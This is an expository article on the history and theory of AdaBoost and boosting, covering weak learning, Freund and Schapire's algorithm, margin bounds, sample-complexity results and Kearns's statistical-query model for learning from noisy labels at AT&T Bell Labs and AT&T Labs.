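# AdaBoost and computational learning theory at AT&amp;T Bell Labs and AT&amp;T Labs

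## The laboratory and the question of weak learning

AdaBoost is an algorithm that combines many crude prediction rules, each right only slightly more often than a coin toss, into one accurate rule. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire devised it at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey and presented it in March 1995. Their paper won the 2003 Gödel Prize, an annual award in theoretical computer science, and Computational Complexity (2003), a blog on that field, noted the award with a short account of the idea. Their colleague Michael Kearns had helped to pose the problem that AdaBoost addresses. At AT&T, Kearns developed a theory of learning from noisy data, and he later wrote *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019) with Aaron Roth, on building privacy and fairness into algorithms. Freund, Schapire and Kearns all worked in computational learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples and how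 much computing a machine needs to learn a rule.

Kearns and his doctoral adviser, Leslie Valiant, posed the weak learning problem at Harvard in 1988–89, before the group existed. The National Academy of Sciences, of which Kearns is a member, dates his work on boosting to those student years. Schapire found the first solution in 1989 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published it in a journal in 1990. Freund found a more efficient solution a year after Schapire's discovery, as a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz. AT&T's only part in this work was a Bell Laboratories scholarship that supported Kearns at Harvard.

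### The laboratory

Kearns worked at the laboratory from 1991 to 2001, according to the biography on his university web page. He started in the machine learning department, which Fernando Pereira headed and where Freund and Schapire also worked, and he ran the artificial intelligence department for his last four years. Freund knew the group before he joined it. In the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis, *Data filtering and distribution modeling algorithms for machine learning* (1993), he thanked Kearns, Schapire and Linda Sellie "in AT&T Bell Labs in Murray Hill", with whom he had worked as a student.

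On 20 September 1995 AT&T announced that it would split into three companies. Bell Labs would go to the new communications equipment company, soon named Lucent Technologies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Restructuring Won't Affect Role of Research and Development Arm* (1995), AT&T's chairman, Robert Allen, promised an "AT&T Labs" for the researchers who worked on communications services. In a 1996 statement on file with the US Federal Election Commission, Lucent said its share was about three-quarters of the old laboratory's resources. Lucent kept most of the chemists and physicists, while AT&T competed for the computer scientists and mathematicians. A reporter recalled in The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004) that the Bell Labs libraries went to Lucent while the librarians went to AT&T.

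The addresses on the group's papers show the change from AT&T Bell Laboratories to AT&T Labs. Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced AdaBoost in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, which lists AT&T Bell Laboratories, 600 Mountain Avenue, Murray Hill. The journal version (Freund and Schapire, 1997) lists AT&T Labs, 180 Park Avenue, Florham Park. *Boosting the margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1997) lists AT&T Labs at Mountain Avenue, so the new laboratory was still working in the old building for a time.

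Kearns told the newspaper's reporter in 2005 that his department had employed about fifteen people and had probably cost more than $2 million a year. He also called it the strongest group of its kind in the world, "or at least right there with the best", though he was judging a department he had headed. He attributed its strength to the way Bell Labs hired. A university department that has just hired one researcher in artificial intelligence is unlikely to hire another the next year, he wrote, whereas Bell Labs would keep hiring in a field once it had chosen it.

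In January 2002 AT&T laid off about 200 scientists at AT&T Labs, nearly half the core research staff. The Star-Ledger listed several well-known researchers who then left voluntarily. Kearns had already left in 2001.

### Learning that is probably approximately correct

Valiant proposed the standard model of learning from examples in 1984. For example, the instances might be all strings of five bits, and the hidden rule, called the concept, might be "the first bit is 1". The learner knows only the class of rules that the concept comes from. It receives correctly labeled instances drawn at random from some distribution and must output its own rule, called a hypothesis. The error of the hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new instance from the same distribution.

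A strong learner takes two numbers, ε and δ, which the user can set as close to zero as they like. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε, and its running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. This is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning because δ allows for an unlucky sample and ε for small mistakes. The guarantee must hold for every concept in the class and every distribution over the instances. This is less demanding than it sounds because the same distribution supplies both the training examples and the test, so an instance too rare to turn up in training adds almost nothing to the error.

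A weak learner must also succeed on every distribution, but it can be much less accurate. Its error may be as high as 1/2 − γ, where γ is its edge over random guessing. This edge can be tiny and can shrink as the problem grows, though no faster than one over a polynomial. The confidence δ matters less because it can be improved by rerunning the learner and checking each hypothesis on fresh examples until a good one appears, whereas no method this simple improves accuracy.

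The weak learner began as a way to prove that learning is hard. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, presented at a conference in 1989 and published in a journal in 1994, starts from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt messages of her own choosing and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she wants. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function, so if she could learn the function from them, she could read other people's messages. For the RSA cipher, guessing just the last bit of a message noticeably better than chance is as hard as recovering the whole message. Even a weak learner for Boolean formulas, or for the simple machines called finite automata, would therefore break RSA. Kearns and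 Valiant wanted the weak definition mainly because it made such impossibility results as strong as possible.

It also left an obvious gap. If a class of rules has a weak learner, must it have a strong one?

### A class project, December 1988

In *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a nine-page project for a machine learning class, Kearns (1988) called this the hypothesis boosting problem. He first showed that the difficulty lies in computing time, not data. Weak learning takes about as many examples as strong learning, and with exponential time to process them, weak learnability implies strong learnability.

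The natural method is to run the weak learner many times on the same distribution and combine the resulting rules by vote. Kearns built a small case in which this fails. The concept is again "the first bit is 1". The weak learner starts with the rule "all five bits are 1" and processes positive examples one at a time, dropping from the rule any bit that is 0 in the example. After each change it tests the rule, and it stops as soon as the rule accepts noticeably more than half of the positive examples. The rule never accepts a negative example, since the first bit always stays in it. Kearns let the positive examples take only four values, with probabilities .51, .24, .24 and .01.

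| Positive example | Probability | Share of rules that accept it | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10111 | .51 | 100% | right |
| 11011 | .24 | 32% | wrong |
| 11101 | .24 | 32% | wrong |
| 11110 | .01 | 2% | wrong |

The string 10111 comes first in about half of all runs. The learner then drops the second bit, and it stops because its rule now accepts .51 of the positive examples. Every run ends when 10111 first appears, because the other three strings together make up only .49. The learner therefore drops the third bit only if 11011 appears before 10111, which has probability .24/.75, or 32 per cent. It drops the fifth bit only if 11110 appears before 10111, which happens in one run out of 52.

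Kearns claimed only the last row of the table, with a slightly rounder figure of 99 runs in 100. Nearly every rule rejects 11110, so the vote does too, and its error can never fall below .01. By his own numbers, the failure is much worse. The vote accepts .51 of the positive examples, exactly what a single typical rule achieves, and more runs would not change that. The class is easy to learn by other means, so the example rules out only repetition without any change in the training distribution.

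Kearns also showed that, if a certain cryptographic assumption is true, no proof that weak learning implies strong learning can rely on weak learning under the target distribution alone. He took a class built on quadratic residues, which are numbers that are perfect squares modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can tell these squares from the relevant non-squares noticeably better than by guessing. Kearns added one special point that is always positive and another that is always negative, and gave each a fixed 1 per cent of the probability on its side. A learner that knows the special points and guesses at random on everything else is right 50.5 per cent of the time, so the class is weakly learnable on these distributions. To be right even 51 per cent of the time, it would have to do noticeably better than guessing at telling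 squares from non-squares, which is impossible under the assumption. A proof must therefore use the weak learner's success on every distribution.

Kearns noted that this does not show that a boosting method must give the weak learner altered distributions, since the promise might imply a strong algorithm in some other way. He therefore needed the five-bit example as well.

Kearns did have one positive result, for learners whose rules are right on all positive examples and on a small fraction of the negative ones. The learner is run repeatedly, and each time the only negative examples it receives are those that every earlier rule got wrong. Each new rule gets some of these right, so a final rule that answers "positive" only when all the rules do can be made as accurate as desired. Kearns called this selection of examples filtering, and he closed with three untested ways of extending it to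 weak learners in general. In the first, an example passes the filter only if all previous rules got it wrong, and in the second, only if a majority did. The third picks one previous rule at random and trains on the examples it got wrong. All three use a majority vote of the rules as the final answer. Kearns hoped to prove one of them correct or else discredit them, and he noted that nobody could yet raise an accuracy slightly above 1/2 even a little further.

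Freund later identified in his thesis the danger of training a new rule only on the examples the last rule got wrong. The new rule may do well on those examples but be wrong on all the others.

### Schapire's theorem

In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) proved that when the distribution of instances is unrestricted, a class is weakly learnable if and only if it is strongly learnable. Kearns and Valiant had given some reason to expect otherwise by showing, again under cryptographic assumptions, that one natural class, the monotone Boolean functions, is weakly but not strongly learnable when all instances are equally likely.

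His construction calls the weak learner three times. The first call uses the original distribution and yields a rule h₁. For the second call, a filter tosses a fair coin for each example it supplies. On heads it waits for an example that h₁ labels correctly, and on tails for one that h₁ labels wrongly. On this new distribution h₁ is right exactly half the time, no better than guessing, so any edge the second rule, h₂, has must come from something h₁ missed. Including examples that h₁ labels correctly also avoids the pitfall of training only on its mistakes. The third call uses only examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, and the final rule takes the majority vote of the three rules.

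If each rule has error at most a on its own distribution, the vote has error at most 3a² − 2a³ on the original one. This is also the chance that at least two of three independent voters err when each errs with probability a, so the filtering gives the same bound that independence would have given. An error of .40 falls only to .352, but Schapire treated the whole procedure as a better learner and applied the procedure again to that learner. Further rounds bring the bound to about .284, .197, .101, .028 and .002.

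If h₁ is very accurate, its mistakes are rare, and the filter could take a very long time to find one. Schapire's algorithm therefore estimates the errors of h₁ and h₂ as it runs, and returns either one if it is already accurate enough.

The theorem makes positive results easier to prove, since it is now enough to find a rule that is right 51 per cent of the time on each distribution. It also implies that if no efficient learner can reach 99.9 per cent accuracy on some class, then none can do even slightly better than guessing on every distribution. The proof relies on the weak learner's guarantee holding across distributions, as Kearns's second result had required.

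### Boost-by-majority

Schapire's final rule is a tree of three-way votes. With six levels, as in the figures above, the tree can require 3⁶ = 729 weak hypotheses. Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, replaced the tree with a single vote.

He reduced the problem to a game. In each round, one player spreads weight over a set of points, and the other must mark points that carry at least 1/2 + γ of the weight. The first player wants nearly every point to be marked in more than half of the rounds. The points stand for training examples, and a mark means the current weak hypothesis labels the example correctly.

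Freund's strategy calculates each point's chance of ending without a majority of marks if a biased coin gave it a mark with probability 1/2 + γ in each remaining round. It then weights the point by how much a mark in the current round would lower that chance. Because the opponent must mark points carrying at least 1/2 + γ of the total weight, the average chance of failure never rises. With (1/(2γ²)) ln(1/ε) rounds, this average starts at ε or less, so it also ends at ε or less. Points that already have a majority, or can no longer reach one, get no weight. In the last round, all the weight is on points exactly one mark short of a majority.

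The formula gives 231 hypotheses for an edge of .10 and a target error of .01, while the recursive method may need as many as 729. Freund also proved that no general boosting method can use fewer hypotheses than his, because an opponent who marks points roughly at random, with the required bias, forces any strategy to take as many rounds.

But both the weights and the number of rounds depend on γ, so the user has to know the edge before starting. Freund and Schapire called this a deficiency. In practice nobody knows a learning algorithm's worst-case edge, and the edge it achieves varies a good deal from one distribution to the next. Boost-by-majority also gains nothing when a weak hypothesis is much better than the assumed minimum. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire presented in 1995, does not need γ in advance.

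## AdaBoost: how it works and why it predicts well

Freund and Schapire developed AdaBoost from a problem about betting. A gambler who keeps losing at the races decides to let his friends bet for him. He stakes the same total on every race and must decide how to divide it among his friends. He doesn't know which friend will do best over the season, so he wants to divide the money so that he ends up not much worse off than if he had given it all to the luckiest one.

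### From Hedge to AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire's solution, Hedge, generalises Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm. All the friends start with the same weight, and the gambler divides his stake in proportion to the weights. After each race, each friend has a loss between 0 and 1, and the gambler multiplies that friend's weight by β raised to the power of the loss, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A friend with no loss keeps all his weight, and one with a loss of 1 keeps only the fraction β.

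With N friends, T races and a suitable β, the gambler's total loss exceeds the best friend's by at most √(2T ln N) + ln N. For ten friends and 1,000 races, this bound is about 70, or 0.07 per race. For a thousand friends, it rises only to about 124. The bound holds however the losses arise, even if an opponent chooses them after seeing how the gambler has divided his money.

Freund and Schapire applied Hedge to boosting by treating the training examples as the "friends" and each new weak hypothesis as a race, which is the reverse of the obvious assignment. An example incurs a loss when the hypothesis labels it correctly, so easy examples lose weight and hard ones make up a growing share of the total weight.

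Hedge already boosts when used this way, but the user needs to know the edge γ to set β, and all the hypotheses get equal votes. AdaBoost instead recalculates β in every round from that round's error, which is why its name begins with "Ada", short for "adaptive" (Freund and Schapire, *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, 1999). This change also cuts the number of rounds needed for the guarantee to about a quarter.

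AdaBoost works on a fixed set of training examples, usually with equal starting weights, and repeats four steps:

1. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and run the weak learner on the weighted examples.
2. Measure the error ε of the weak hypothesis that comes back, which is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Set β = ε/(1 − ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each correctly labelled example by β, and leave the other weights alone.

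The final rule is a weighted vote in which each hypothesis has weight ln(1/β). A hypothesis with an error of 10 per cent has a weight of 2.20, one with an error of 30 per cent has 0.85, and one that does no better than guessing has zero. If a learning program cannot handle weighted examples, the user can draw a new training set at random, with each example's chance of selection proportional to its weight.

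### Three rounds on ten examples

If ten examples each have weight 1/10 and the first hypothesis gets three of them wrong, its error is 0.3, so β is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the seven correctly classified examples by β, which lowers each to 3/70 and the total weight to 0.6. After rescaling to a total of 1, the weight of each misclassified example has risen to 1/6 and that of each correctly classified one has fallen to 1/14.

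The three missed examples now hold exactly half the weight, so the old hypothesis has an error of one half on the new distribution. This happens in every round, whatever the hypothesis's original error. The reweighting forces the weak learner to find a different hypothesis, as the filter in Schapire's 1990 construction did for the second hypothesis.

Suppose the second hypothesis misses three examples that the first got right, and the third misses three that the first two got right. These two hypotheses have weighted errors of 3/14 and 3/22, and the three votes are 0.85, 1.30 and 1.85.

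| Examples | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Weight in round 3 | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three missed by the first hypothesis | 1/10 | 1/6 | 7/66 | 0.58 |
| Three missed by the second | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/6 | 0.35 |
| Three missed by the third | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/22 | 0.08 |
| One never missed | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/22 | 1.00 |

The combined vote labels all ten examples correctly, although each hypothesis alone gets three wrong. The margin in the last column is the share of the vote for the right label minus the share for the wrong one. It is positive whenever the vote is right, but for three examples it is barely above zero.

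### Why the training error falls

Write εₜ for the error in round t and γₜ = 1/2 − εₜ for the edge. Freund and Schapire proved that

training error ≤ ∏ 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)) ≤ exp(−2 Σ γₜ²),

where the product and the sum run over all rounds. The proof follows the weights without rescaling them, from a starting total of 1, and has three steps.

1. In each round the misclassified examples hold a share εₜ of the weight and keep it. The rest hold 1 − εₜ, which multiplication by βₜ reduces to εₜ. The total therefore shrinks by a factor of 2εₜ, and at the end it equals the product of all the 2εₜ.
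2. If the final vote gets an example wrong, the hypotheses that labelled it correctly had at most half of the total vote. Each of them cut the example's weight by its own βₜ. Because the votes are logarithms of 1/βₜ, the example must still have at least √(∏ βₜ) of its starting weight.
3. The examples that the final vote gets wrong cannot together weigh more than all the examples. The training error times √(∏ βₜ) is therefore at most ∏ 2εₜ, and dividing gives the bound.

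If every hypothesis has an error of 30 per cent, each round multiplies the bound on the training error by 0.917. After 27 rounds the bound is below 1/10. Since the error on ten examples can only be a multiple of 1/10, all ten must then be classified correctly. At 40 per cent the factor is 0.980, and 113 rounds are needed to guarantee this. These are worst-case figures, and in the three-round example the actual error reaches zero while the bound is still 0.52.

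For an edge of 0.10 and a target error of 0.01, the exponential form of the bound gives 231 rounds, the same as for boost-by-majority. Any hypothesis with an edge above 0.10 lowers the bound faster.

### The 1996 experiments

Harris Drucker, Schapire and Patrice Simard had earlier tested Schapire's original method on character recognition. In *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm*, Freund and Schapire (1996) tested AdaBoost more broadly, on 27 benchmark problems from a public collection. The smallest had 47 examples, and others had several thousand.

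Freund and Schapire compared AdaBoost with bagging, a method by the statistician Leo Breiman. Bagging draws random samples from the training set with replacement, runs the learner on each sample and combines the resulting rules by voting. AdaBoost also combines rules by voting, so any difference in results should come mostly from its concentration on hard examples. They used three weak learners. One looked for the best test on a single attribute, another looked for the best combination of such tests joined by "and", and the third was C4.5, a program for building decision trees.

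With the two simple learners, boosting did "significantly and uniformly better than bagging". With C4.5 it did only slightly better, and Freund and Schapire called those results less compelling. C4.5 is hardly a weak learner, so boosting has less to improve. Boosting single-attribute tests produced classifiers that were quite good even compared with C4.5.

An error below one half can be hard for a weak hypothesis to achieve when there are more than two labels. Random guessing among ten digits, for example, is wrong 90 per cent of the time. A second version of AdaBoost lets a weak hypothesis give several plausible labels, such as both 7 and 9 for a badly written digit. The algorithm then puts weights on pairs of an example and a wrong label, so the learner concentrates on the wrong labels it still confuses with the right ones.

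The character-recognition experiment used handwritten digits and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one. Boosting selected a small set of stored images that classified almost as accurately as the complete set, with a lower test error than the standard method for reducing the set. Freund and Schapire later printed the digits with the largest weights after 4, 12 and 25 rounds. For many of them, the two leading candidate labels were 4 and 9, or 7 and 9.

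Test errors in the experiments were much lower than the theory could explain, which Freund and Schapire called "a clear defect in our theoretical understanding".

### Margins and the error on new examples

A rule that fits the training examples perfectly is of little use if it fails on new ones. The 1997 paper addressed this problem using the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is by the size of the largest set of instances that its rules can label in every possible way. If the weak hypotheses have VC dimension d, the combined rule after T rounds has VC dimension at most 2(d + 1)(T + 1) log₂(e(T + 1)). For d = 2, this limit is about 320 after ten rounds and 68,500 after a thousand. The bound on the gap between training and test error grows roughly as √(Td/m), where m is the number of training examples, which suggests stopping early.

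In practice, running AdaBoost for more rounds often improved its predictions. In a letter-recognition problem reported by Schapire and colleagues, a single C4.5 tree had a test error of 13.8 per cent, and bagging 1,000 trees cut it to 6.6 per cent. AdaBoost fitted the training set perfectly after five trees, with a test error of 8.4 per cent. By the thousandth tree, when the combined rule had more than two million nodes, the test error had dropped to 3.1 per cent.

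They argue that the training error does not measure how decisively the vote comes out. After five rounds the training error was already zero, since every training example had a positive margin, but 7.7 per cent of the margins were below 0.5. After 100 rounds, none were.

Schapire and colleagues proved that, for any threshold θ above zero, the error on new examples is with high probability at most the share of training examples with margin θ or less, plus a term of order √(d/(mθ²)), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of rounds. If a small committee is drawn at random from the weak hypotheses, each with probability equal to its share of the vote, it will almost always agree with the full vote on examples with large margins. A vote of a thousand trees that produces large margins therefore behaves much like a small committee, and there are far fewer possible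 small committees than large votes.

In *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, Schapire (2002) also uses von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory to show that there is good reason to expect large margins. If, for every weighting of the training examples, some weak hypothesis has an edge of at least γ, then some weighted vote gives every example a margin of at least 2γ. AdaBoost does not always find the best such vote, but it provably raises the margins.

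The theory explained the shape of the curves much better than their height. Schapire and colleagues admitted that their bounds were too loose for practical predictions. AdaBoost also sometimes overfits.

### Breiman's objection

Breiman tested the margin explanation with an algorithm he designed, arc-gv, that maximizes the smallest margin. If large margins were the reason for AdaBoost's success, arc-gv should have predicted better than AdaBoost. It produced larger margins, but its test error was higher in almost every case. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

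The bound also depends on the complexity of the weak hypotheses, which Breiman had tried to hold constant by giving all his trees the same number of leaves. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the comparison with 500 rounds of 16-leaf trees and confirmed his finding, but they noticed that arc-gv's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's. A deep tree reaches some of its decisions through a long chain of tests, which makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data.

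| Data set | Average tree depth (AdaBoost / arc-gv) | Smallest margin (AdaBoost / arc-gv) | Test error, % (AdaBoost / arc-gv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 7.23 / 8.89 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 3.46 / 7.69 |
| Breast cancer | 7.86 / 9.71 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.46 / 3.04 |
| Splice | 6.67 / 7.12 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 3.18 / 3.45 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.70 / 7.39 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 2.04 / 2.38 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 7.41 / 7.47 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 1.76 |

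The explanation fits some rows better than others. Depth alone can hardly account for the results on the digits 1 and 7, where the depths are nearly identical but arc-gv's error is almost twice AdaBoost's.

Reyzin and Schapire then switched to decision stumps, which are trees with a single test and so cannot differ in depth. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five data sets, though never by more than 0.7 percentage points. Arc-gv's smallest margin was larger on three data sets, but AdaBoost's average margin was far higher on all five (0.27 against 0.07 for breast cancer, for example). These results do not contradict the bound, because it depends on the whole distribution of margins.

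This reply makes Breiman's results compatible with the margin theory but does not establish that margins keep the test error low. A decisive test would need weak hypotheses of fixed complexity for which arc-gv achieves uniformly higher margins. Reyzin and Schapire could not find any, and they left the question open.

In *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) proved the first margin bound that cannot be improved by more than a constant factor when the weak hypotheses come from a finite set.

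### How many examples boosting needs

A separate line of work looks at how much data a boosting algorithm needs in the worst case. Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, settled this up to constant factors. To reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, the best possible algorithm needs on the order of

d/(γ²ε) + ln(1/δ)/ε

examples. When the first term dominates, halving the target error doubles the data, and halving the edge quadruples it.

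AdaBoost does not achieve this. In *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023) constructed a weak learner with which AdaBoost needs more training examples by a factor of about ln(1/ε). AdaBoost never reduces a training example's weight to zero, so the weak learner can identify which instances are missing from the training set. It returns rules that have the required edge on the training examples but are wrong slightly more than half the time on a fixed batch of missing instances, and these mistakes accumulate over many rounds. Ordinary learning programs are not designed to do this, so the result limits what anyone can guarantee for AdaBoost but is little evidence of how it typically performs.

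In July 2026 Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, proved that the shortfall is no worse than that. With n training examples, AdaBoost's error is at most of the order of

d ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n,

and the 2023 construction shows that this is tight over a wide range of values. The optimal rate is the same without the logarithm. For 100,000 examples, d = 10 and an edge of 0.1, the logarithm is about 4.6. Høgsgaard credits exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5 for the idea of the proof.

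The new bound applies once AdaBoost has run for ln(n)/γ² rounds, and it holds however much longer the algorithm runs. Extra rounds are therefore safe as long as the weak learner keeps its edge, although the 1997 bound had suggested they were dangerous.

A simple remedy for the shortfall combines bagging and AdaBoost, the two rivals of 1996. The user draws several random samples from the training set, as in bagging, runs AdaBoost on each and takes a majority vote of the results. This reaches the optimal rate with modest extra computing. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) compares how many times each method calls the weak learner. With 100,000 examples, and leaving out constants and a common factor of 1/γ², AdaBoost makes about 12 calls, the bagged version about 130, and Larsen and Ritzert's original algorithm about 10,000. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin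 Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, showed that a vote of just three large-margin classifiers is enough if the goal is only the best average error.

These rates are for the worst class of weak hypotheses with a given VC dimension, and simple rules can do better. In *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) replaced d/γ² with a measure of how expressive votes over a particular class are at a given edge. For stumps on a fixed number of features, this measure grows roughly in proportion to 1/γ as the edge shrinks, so halving a small edge only about doubles the data needed.

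### The Gödel Prize

All these rates assume that some rule in the class labels every instance correctly. Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026) point out in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* that real data rarely satisfy this assumption and that AdaBoost relies on it heavily. Without it, an algorithm can at best come within ε of the best rule in the class, and the data it needs grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that factor rises from 100 to 10,000. Wrong labels in the training set cause AdaBoost particular trouble.

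The 2003 Gödel Prize recognized AdaBoost partly for its success in reducing errors on benchmarks "even while its theoretical assumptions are not known to hold". One of those assumptions is that the weak learner keeps its edge over random guessing in every round. The citation, published by the theoretical computer science group SIGACT as *2003 Gödel Prize* (2003), also praises the algorithm's elegance, simple implementation and wide applicability, and credits it with prompting a surge of research in statistics, artificial intelligence and data mining.

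## Statistical queries: learning from noisy labels and private data

All the guarantees for AdaBoost assume that the training labels are correct. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed the simplest model of wrong labels, classification noise, in 1988. Each training label is wrong with a fixed probability η below one half, independently of the others. The instances are not corrupted, and the learner must still find a rule that predicts the correct labels. As η approaches one half, the labels become almost random, so the learner may take time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η) as well as in the usual quantities.

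Label noise does the most harm to algorithms that act on single examples. In Kearns's five-bit example, the learner permanently drops any bit that is 0 in a positive example, so one negative example mislabeled as positive can make it drop the bit that matters.

### Noise and boosting

AdaBoost's reweighting creates a similar weakness, because a mislabelled example keeps gaining weight as good hypotheses contradict its label. After five rounds with a weighted error of 30 per cent each, an example that all five hypotheses got wrong has about 69 times the weight of one that all five got right, if the two started with equal weight.

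Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved a severe limit on boosters that add one weak hypothesis at a time to reduce a total penalty, where each example's penalty is a convex function of its margin. This family includes AdaBoost and LogitBoost, another widely used method. For every such booster and every noise rate above zero, there is a simple data set that the booster learns efficiently from clean labels but cannot learn to better than 50 per cent accuracy from noisy ones. Neither stopping early nor limiting the total size of the votes prevents this.

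A convex penalty keeps growing, at least linearly, as the vote moves further against an example's label. The booster may therefore misclassify many clean examples that it could get narrowly right in order to reduce its large losses on a few mislabelled ones. But Long and Servedio tailored each data set to the booster and the noise rate, so their theorem describes a worst case and does not imply that a few wrong labels will ruin AdaBoost's performance on ordinary data.

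The cause is also in dispute. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the form of the final rule rather than to the penalty or the algorithm. The rule is a weighted vote, so its boundary in the space of the weak hypotheses' answers must be flat. This agrees with an exception that Long and Servedio themselves noted. Some boosters arrange their hypotheses in a branching program, which sends each instance along a path of tests, and these boosters provably reach high accuracy despite classification noise.

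### Asking for probabilities

Kearns approached noise by restricting what the learner may see. He presented the idea in 1993 and published the full version in 1998, as *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. In his model the learner asks for estimates of probabilities and never receives individual examples. It specifies a property of labelled examples, such as "bit 3 is on and the label is 1", and a tolerance α, and receives a number within α of the property's true probability. The property must be quick to check on any one example, and 1/α may grow only polynomially. The model has no confidence parameter δ because the answers are always within the tolerance.

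With clean data, a learner can answer a statistical query by counting examples. A tolerance of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 examples, and the same large sample can be used for many queries. Kearns's main theorem is that any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable with classification noise at any rate below one half.

The proof shows how to recover each true probability from the noisy one. Suppose that a feature is on in half of all instances, the noise rate η is 0.2, and the learner wants the probability that the feature is on and the label is 1. In the noisy sample, this probability is 0.34.

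1. When the feature is off, the property fails whatever the label is. When it is on, flipping the label changes the answer. The learner can separate the two cases by looking only at the instance, which the noise does not touch.
2. Let P be the true probability. Instances with the feature on and label 0 then have probability 0.5 − P. Noise leaves 80 per cent of the true 1s in place and turns 20 per cent of the 0s into 1s, so 0.34 = 0.8P + 0.2(0.5 − P) = 0.1 + 0.6P.
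3. Solving for P gives 0.24/0.6, or 0.40.

In general, if the label matters for a share p of the instances and the property fails on all the others, then

P = (noisy probability − ηp)/(1 − 2η).

Some properties also hold on instances where the label doesn't matter. The learner can estimate the proportion of such instances directly, subtract it before correcting for noise, and add it back afterwards.

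Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies any sampling error, so the required sample size grows with the square of 1/(1 − 2η). It is 2.8 times the size needed with clean data when η = 0.2, 25 times when η = 0.4 and 2,500 times when η = 0.49.

The learner must also know η fairly accurately. A guess of 0.25 in the example would give 0.43 instead of 0.40. Kearns runs the learning algorithm once for each of many closely spaced values of η and keeps the hypothesis that agrees best with a large noisy sample. This works because a hypothesis with true error e disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)e. At η = 0.2, a perfect hypothesis disagrees with 20 per cent of the labels, and one with 10 per cent error disagrees with 26 per cent.

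Before this theorem, researchers had found noise-tolerant algorithms only in isolated cases. Kearns showed that nearly every class then known to be efficiently learnable was also learnable from statistical queries, often after modest changes to the existing algorithm. For example, the learner that drops bits can query how often each bit is 0 among positive examples and drop only the bits whose frequency of 0s is clearly above zero. The converted algorithm can require much more data. When only k of the bits matter, the amount of data grows as k³ in Kearns's version, compared with k in the noise-free original.

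The noise rate doesn't have to be constant. Kearns allowed bursts of errors, such as those from a machine that occasionally malfunctions, provided the average rate stays below a bound that is less than one half. Shuffling the sample makes such errors look almost like ordinary classification noise. But the errors must still be independent of the instances. Human labellers who make more mistakes on hard cases break this condition, and learning is then much more limited.

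### Boosting with statistical queries

Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur showed in 1993 that boosting works within Kearns's model. Boosting can turn a weak learner that uses only statistical queries into a strong learner that also uses only these queries, and by Kearns's theorem the strong learner tolerates noise.

A booster changes the distribution, but the answers to statistical queries describe only the original one. In Schapire's 1990 construction, for example, the second distribution gives equal total weight to the examples that the first hypothesis, h₁, classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. The probability of a property under this distribution is therefore the average of its rates in the two groups. The rate among the mistakes is the probability that the property holds and h₁ is wrong, divided by the probability that h₁ is wrong. The learner can estimate both probabilities with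 statistical queries about the original distribution, so it can correct both for noise.

This is compatible with Long and Servedio's theorem because the two kinds of booster use the labels differently. AdaBoost, run directly on a noisy sample, gives extra weight to examples whose labels disagree with the weak hypothesis, even when those labels are false. A booster that uses corrected queries gives extra weight to the instances that h₁ actually gets wrong, although it cannot identify which labels are false. It needs a good estimate of η, a weak learner that can work from queries, and tighter tolerances when h₁'s mistakes are rare.

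### Parity functions

Kearns found that parity functions are efficiently learnable from clean examples but not from statistical queries. A parity function labels an n-bit input 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. Each clean example gives a linear equation modulo 2, where the unknowns record which bits are in the subset. Slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to solve for all the unknowns.

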